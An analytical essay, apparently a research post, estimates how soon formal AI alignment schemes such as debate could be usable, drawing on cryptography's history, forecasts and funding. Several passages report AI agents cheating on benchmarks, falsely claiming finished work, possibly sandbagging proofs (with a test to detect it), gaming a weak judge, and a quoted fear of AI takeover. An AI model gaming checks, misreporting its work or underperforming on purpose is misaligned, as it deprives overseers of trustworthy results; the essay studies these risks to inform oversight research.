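Lean confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but somebody has to check that these express what the theorist meant. In Lean, dividing one whole number by another drops the remainder, so 1/10 is 0. Suppose a theorist wants to prove that an oversight protocol works if at most a tenth of the judge's n answers are wrong, and writes the limit as (1/10)·n in whole numbers. The limit is then 0, so Lean would accept a correct proof of a theorem that covers only judges who never make a mistake.

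Experienced users know about this mistake. A subtler one in a new definition of honesty or stability would be harder to spot, because there is no accepted definition to compare it with.

People also have to understand a proof well enough to adapt it, because developers rarely use the exact scheme in the theorem. Moshkovitz found the paper on the unique games conjecture impossible to read without AI help, and had to ask a model to piece together the completeness and soundness of one component from claims scattered through the text. AI can evidently help people understand proofs as well as produce them, but Moshkovitz still needed the expertise to know what to ask.

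No proof checker can determine how many real questions meet a theorem's conditions. Resolution, Irving's organisation, accepts this in its launch announcement. It aims to prove guarantees about simplified training processes and then bring real training as close to those processes as possible, not to prove that neural networks are safe. Because the theories will be so simple, it expects experiments to add confidence even after a formal proof.

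Resolution also suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says today's models lack the judgment of the best researchers. Irving hopes a good definition will account for things researchers have already seen. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start praising dictators, and a model that likes owls can pass this preference to another model through training data made up only of numbers. He would like a simple mathematical description of training in which both effects appear. AI systems could test many candidate descriptions against such examples, although one that fits every known effect might still miss an effect that appears only in more capable models.

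### Experiments are easy to automate too

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had five AI agents work on each of ten faults in small language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user who is wrong. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one graphics card, and compared its score with the others. The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

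For seven of the faults, the team also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking about six hours on average to do so. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for six researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the graphics cards, while one researcher cost up to $1,200.

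The comparison favors the agents, because they could test about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't test theirs at all. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. But the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that theory is the part of alignment research that AI can automate, since a benchmark could check the results of these experiments much as a proof checker checks proofs.

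*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote, puts proving a theorem and writing code for an experiment in the same category, as tasks with clear standards of success. In both cases, the hard part is deciding what the result implies about a more capable model. Irving's better argument for theory is that it can describe such a model before it exists, while a benchmark can test only existing models. But this advantage doesn't make theory easier to automate.

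### Turning proofs into software

Guan and colleagues recently used AI to help implement their rewinding protocol for checking AI models. They disclose that AI tools wrote large portions of the code, drafted parts of the paper, searched the literature and helped with calculations. The team checked all of this work, and came up with the protocol without AI. They published a working implementation about three months after the theory of robust computations that it builds on. For secure multi-party computation (MPC) and short proofs for general programs (SNARKs), the same step took 17 and 20 years. AI doesn't fully explain the shorter delay, because the team could also reuse parts of existing proof systems and only needed to run a toy problem.

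Coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, according to Resolution. Much of the work of making a protocol efficient suits them because it is easy to test whether a faster version gives the same results as the old one. AI could therefore greatly speed up the kind of work that cut the computation needed for Pepper's proofs by a factor of about 10²⁰.

### The queue for testing

When AI speeds up the early stages of research, work can pile up at the later ones. Four days after OpenAI released its 372 results, Leech and colleagues reported that 42% had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that people who have to review large amounts of AI-generated research quickly are likely to miss more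 mistakes.

Some alignment tests are especially slow. In one debate protocol, measuring a close split of opinion precisely enough takes about 350,000 human answers, and AI labour doesn't make people answer faster. A model could answer for them, but only after someone had shown that it predicts their answers accurately. Testing whether debate teaches a leading model to be honest would require training one through debate, which takes months and needs an AI company's cooperation. Resolution predicts that some of the strongest models will be out of reach for outside researchers who don't invest heavily in security.

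### Models that cheat or hold back

Models may also misreport their own work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. A proof checker protects against this because it would reject a false proof.

But a model could sabotage the research by deliberately failing to find proofs, and this would be hard to notice because models usually fail at hard problems even when they try their best. Researchers could test for sabotage by comparing the model's success rate on AI safety problems with its rate on equally hard ordinary problems. If it solved 10% of the safety problems and 20% of the ordinary ones, they would need about 200 independent problems in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

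### Which stages AI can speed up

| Work | What catches mistakes | How much AI can speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a precise statement | A proof checker | Greatly, and already does |
| Writing and optimising software | Tests and timings | Greatly, and already does |
| Finding a more efficient protocol | Proofs and timings | Probably a lot |
| Measuring whether a theorem's conditions hold | Human judgments and training runs | Somewhat |
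| Choosing definitions | Expert opinion and known examples | Unclear |
| Getting a developer to use the scheme | Nothing comparable | Very little |

In the ten cryptographic cases that reached production, the median time from the first implementation to production was seven years. If AI had implemented each result as soon as the proof existed, and nothing else had changed, the median delay from proof to production would have fallen from 17 years to seven.

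AI might have shortened those seven years as well. Private lookups and encrypted computation were held up for much of that time by a lack of better methods, which AI could have helped to find. But lattice-based encryption was already fast in the 1990s, and 24 years still passed after its first implementation before it had users who needed it.

### Who pays

Funding for alignment research has grown quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute started a fund in July 2025 with over £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The total had reached £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants (UK AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (OpenAI, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). The fund and the US National Science Foundation both supported the work on rewinding.

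A much larger sum followed in July 2026, when Resolution announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Resolution had existed only since June. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving describes the grant as its largest ever for AI safety. The grant is eight times the reported budget of DARPA's first programme on encrypted computation, though Resolution will spend some of it on experiments.

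Money may no longer be the main constraint. Resolution says the field already struggles to spend what donors offer because experienced researchers are scarce. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and it gets $52 million of the grant only if it hires successfully and needs the computing power.

These grants couldn't pay for deployment. If training a leading model costs $1 billion, a method two to ten times as expensive adds $1 billion to $9 billion. That is six to 56 times Resolution's whole grant, so an AI company or a government would have to pay.

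A company might do so willingly if the method saved it money elsewhere. If a lawyer spends a minute on each passage and charges $300 an hour, reading a 10,000-passage contract to produce a single training signal costs $50,000. Having the lawyer read 300 random passages would cost $1,500, and a proved protocol could make that sufficient if the task were robust enough. But having another model judge the answer costs even less, and Irving believes companies already train their models this way.

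Irving thinks the alignment methods that work may well be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't. If training normally takes three months, a method two to ten times slower would take six to 30 months, and a company that adopted it alone could fall far behind its rivals. He therefore wants governments to help coordinate a slowdown, which he said should start "now", and thinks even a little pressure could be enough.

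He thinks fewer than ten people, including the heads of AI companies and a few national leaders, could bring it about if they agreed. But he says the company heads want to slow down only if the others do too. The first users of new cryptography rarely faced this problem. Danish farmers, for example, could hide their bids from Danisco without waiting for farmers elsewhere to do the same.

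## An estimate for present-day schemes

To estimate whether debate could become a usable tool in time, we need a deadline, the amount of work left, and how fast people and AI can do it. The cryptographic record gives a figure for the work, but most of the other inputs are guesses. The calculation is our own, and it is more useful for comparing the inputs than for its final percentage.

### The deadline

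In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when AI will reach two milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* is so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* beats the best human experts at virtually every task. The estimates assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose.

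*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports a new date from Sentinel, another forecasting group. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the AI Futures Project has moved its dates too far forward, and also covers a slower forecast by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | Superintelligence | Most likely in two to three years, possibly ten |
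| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027, probably by the end of 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

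Irving's date depends on how soon models become good at tasks that need judgment, where no program can check the result. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says he expects companies to achieve this by buying and generating ever more varied training data. If that data takes much longer to collect, he thinks ten or even 20 years is possible, and he hopes it takes that long.

These dates can shift a lot in a few months. In February, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in their own 2025 scenario. At that pace, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had barely changed. Then METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress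 about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model.

Forecasts of slow AI progress have recently been less accurate than forecasts of fast progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Professional-level forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated the pace most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is a reason to take the short deadlines seriously, though 18 months is a brief test.

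We use deadlines of two, five and ten years from December 2026. Even two years may be too long. A company that replaced its researchers with AI in 2027 would already be relying on work that people couldn't fully check, so it would need good oversight before superintelligence arrived. It would also have to choose its oversight method before training the model, and training takes months.

### Calculating the wait

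Suppose that W years of work remain at the pace of the cryptographic record. A share f of the work can't go any faster, such as collecting human judgments or persuading a company to adopt the scheme. AI makes the rest go s times faster. Then

wait = fW + (1 − f)W/s.

Computer engineers use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. The ten cryptographic results that reached production took a median of about 25 years from the original idea. At that pace, debate would need about 17 more years, since eight have passed. If AI could speed up all the remaining work, it would have to do so by a factor of about 17/2 = 8.5 to meet a two-year deadline.

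Now suppose a fifth of the work can't go faster. That fifth takes 0.2 × 17 = 3.4 years, so debate misses a two-year deadline however fast the rest goes. To meet a five-year deadline, researchers would have to fit the other 13.6 years of work into 1.6 years, which again requires an 8.5-fold speed-up.

We could instead count from 2023, when the first protocol for debaters with limited computing power appeared, and add the 17-year median from feasibility proof to production, which gives an estimate of 2040.

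| Delay assumed | Clock starts | Work left (W) | Speed-up needed for two years if f = 0 | Shortest possible wait if f = 0.2 | Speed-up needed for five years if f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2018 | 17 years | 8.5 | 3.4 years | 8.5 |
| 17 years | 2018 | 9 years | 4.5 | 1.8 years | 2.3 |
| 25 years | 2023 | 22 years | 11 | 4.4 years | 29 |
| 17 years | 2023 | 14 years | 7 | 2.8 years | 5.1 |

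For debate, the 25-year delay starts in 2018, the year of the idea, and the 17-year delay starts in 2023, the year of the proof. That leaves 17 and 14 years of work, respectively. Both figures are slightly low because they include results that reached production sooner than debate still could. Identity-based encryption took only two years from its proof, and three have already passed since debate's. Without identity-based encryption, the median delay from proof is 21 years, which leaves 18 for debate. The same correction to the count from 2018 also leaves 18.

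### A speed-up that also moves the deadline

If alignment theory sped up 1.7-fold, as Anthropic's research is estimated to have done, 17 years of work would take ten. The estimate covers AI progress as a whole, including its slow parts, so f doesn't enter separately. But AI's contribution is growing. If the speed-up started at 1.7 and doubled every year, the same work would take about three years.

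The same acceleration brings superintelligence closer. If the speed-up holds steady at 1.7 times and superintelligence is two years away, building it takes 3.4 years of work at the old pace, while getting debate ready takes 17. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, superintelligence arrives first. Debate would be ready in time only if its speed-up were five times as large as the one for AI development.

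So a fast general pace of AI research is evidence that theory will arrive in time only if AI helps alignment theory *more* than it helps developers build stronger models. Irving's argument that proofs are easy to check is a reason to think it does, but developers can also check much of their own work automatically, by running the code or scoring the model.

### From a wait to a probability

We can use the individual delays to show the spread that a median leaves out. Nine of the ten completed results took more than three years to go from proof to production. Three years have already passed for debate, so subtracting three from each of those nine delays leaves 2, 7, 9, 10, 18, 21, 22, 24 and 32 years of work.

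Suppose f is 0.2 and s is 5. Each year of work at the old pace then takes 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36 years, so a five-year deadline allows almost 14 years of work at the old pace. Four of the nine results would meet that deadline: zero-knowledge identification, public-key encryption, fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) and blind signatures. A two-year deadline allows 5.6 years of work, which would be enough only for zero-knowledge identification.

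People eventually used all of these results, but many theorems are never used, so we'll assume a 50% chance that debate ever reaches production. The proof's assumptions also have to hold for real AI systems. Nobody has measured how often they do, so the 30% used here is a guess.

For a five-year deadline, the chance that debate becomes a usable tool in time is then

4/9 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 7%.

The estimate falls to about 2% for a two-year deadline and rises to 13% for a ten-year one. Paul Christiano's estimate of about 10% for the Alignment Research Center's most ambitious goals is similar in size, but he was judging a different scheme and didn't use the cryptographic record.

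### What changes the answer most

Here is what happens to the 7% when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Value used | Less favourable value | More favourable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 5 years | 2 years: 1.7% | 10 years: 13% |
| Chance that the assumptions hold | 30% | 10%: 2.2% | 60%: 13% |
| Chance of ever reaching production | 50% | 20%: 2.7% | 80%: 11% |
| Share that can't go faster (f) | 0.2 | 0.5: 3.3% | 0: 13% |
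| Speed-up of the rest (s) | 5 | 2: 3.3% | 20: 8.3% |

The estimate depends most on the deadline and the assumptions, and much less on the starting date. Counting from the idea in 2018 instead of the proof in 2023 gives 5%.

A further speed-up also makes little difference. Making AI researchers four times as productive, by raising s from 5 to 20, increases the chance by less than two percentage points. Removing the part of the work that can't be sped up would double the chance. People planning this research might therefore gain more by starting the slow work early than by buying more computing power for proofs.

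The formula assumes that the slow work and the fast work happen one after the other. With 14 years of work left, f = 0.2 and s = 5, the slow part takes 2.8 years and the rest takes about 2.2, for a total of about five years. If both could happen at the same time, the total would be 2.8 years. Some of the slow work could start now, such as measuring how many errors it takes to change a conclusion. Other parts have to wait, since a company can't train a leading model by debate before the software exists.

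The chance would be about 0.2% if every input took its less favourable value and 48% if every input took its more favourable one, so the 7% shouldn't carry much weight by itself. The inputs also depend on one another. AI is most likely to arrive within two years if it is greatly speeding up research, so a short deadline probably comes with a high s. But even with s = 20, a two-year deadline gives a chance of only about 3%.

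A pause in AI development that extended the deadline from two years to five would raise the chance of meeting it from 1.7% to 6.7%. If the pause also made developers willing to accept slower methods, as Irving expects, the chance of ever reaching production would rise too. An increase in that chance from 50% to 80% would bring the total to 11%. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano is calling for a pause as well, because he thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

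Trying several approaches helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Resolution, Irving's organisation, has six initial research areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, the personalities that models learn, the theory of idealised agents, and philosophy. Irving doesn't expect all of them to succeed and says one could be enough. If each had an independent 7% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about a third. This estimate is generous, because most of these areas are at an earlier stage than debate. They also share a deadline. If the deadline is two years away and each area has a 1.7% chance, the combined chance drops to about 10%.

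### Narrow tools and informal versions

A narrower tool could be ready much sooner. Text watermarking took about two years from Aaronson's idea to Google's use of a similar method. Suppose another tool would take two years at the old pace, with half of that time spent persuading a company to adopt it. With s = 5, the wait is 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 years. Such a tool could meet a two-year deadline even with very little help from AI.

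A narrow tool's assumptions are also easier to test. Google can run its watermark detector on text whose origin it already knows and count the mistakes. But a watermark doesn't stop a model from sabotaging research.

Companies don't have to wait to use a scheme's ideas informally. All the leading companies already use some form of scalable oversight, and DeepSeek trained a released model with a method close to debate, seven years after the original debate paper. By that standard, the optimists about theory were right. But the companies don't have the scheme's theoretical guarantee, and without it they can't tell from today's models whether their version will still work on much stronger ones.

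Irving gives two reasons to doubt that it will. First, current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of argument, while people can debate for hours, so today's experiments don't include the long, complicated debates that a superintelligence could have. Second, a Go program that trains only against a weak opponent learns moves that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. A model that trains against a weak judge might similarly learn to win the judge's approval rather than to be right.

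A proved scheme will add little if the informal methods work anyway. Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that present methods break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. If we take 25% and assume that such a breakdown is independent of the 7% chance that a proved form of debate is ready, the proved form would be both needed and ready in slightly under 2% of cases (0.25 × 7%). This estimate may be too high, because a mistake shared by all human judges could make both the informal method and the proved one fail.

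Theorists could still help improve the informal methods by working out which versions fail. If that takes only six months to a year, as Irving hopes, the results would arrive in time for a two-year deadline.
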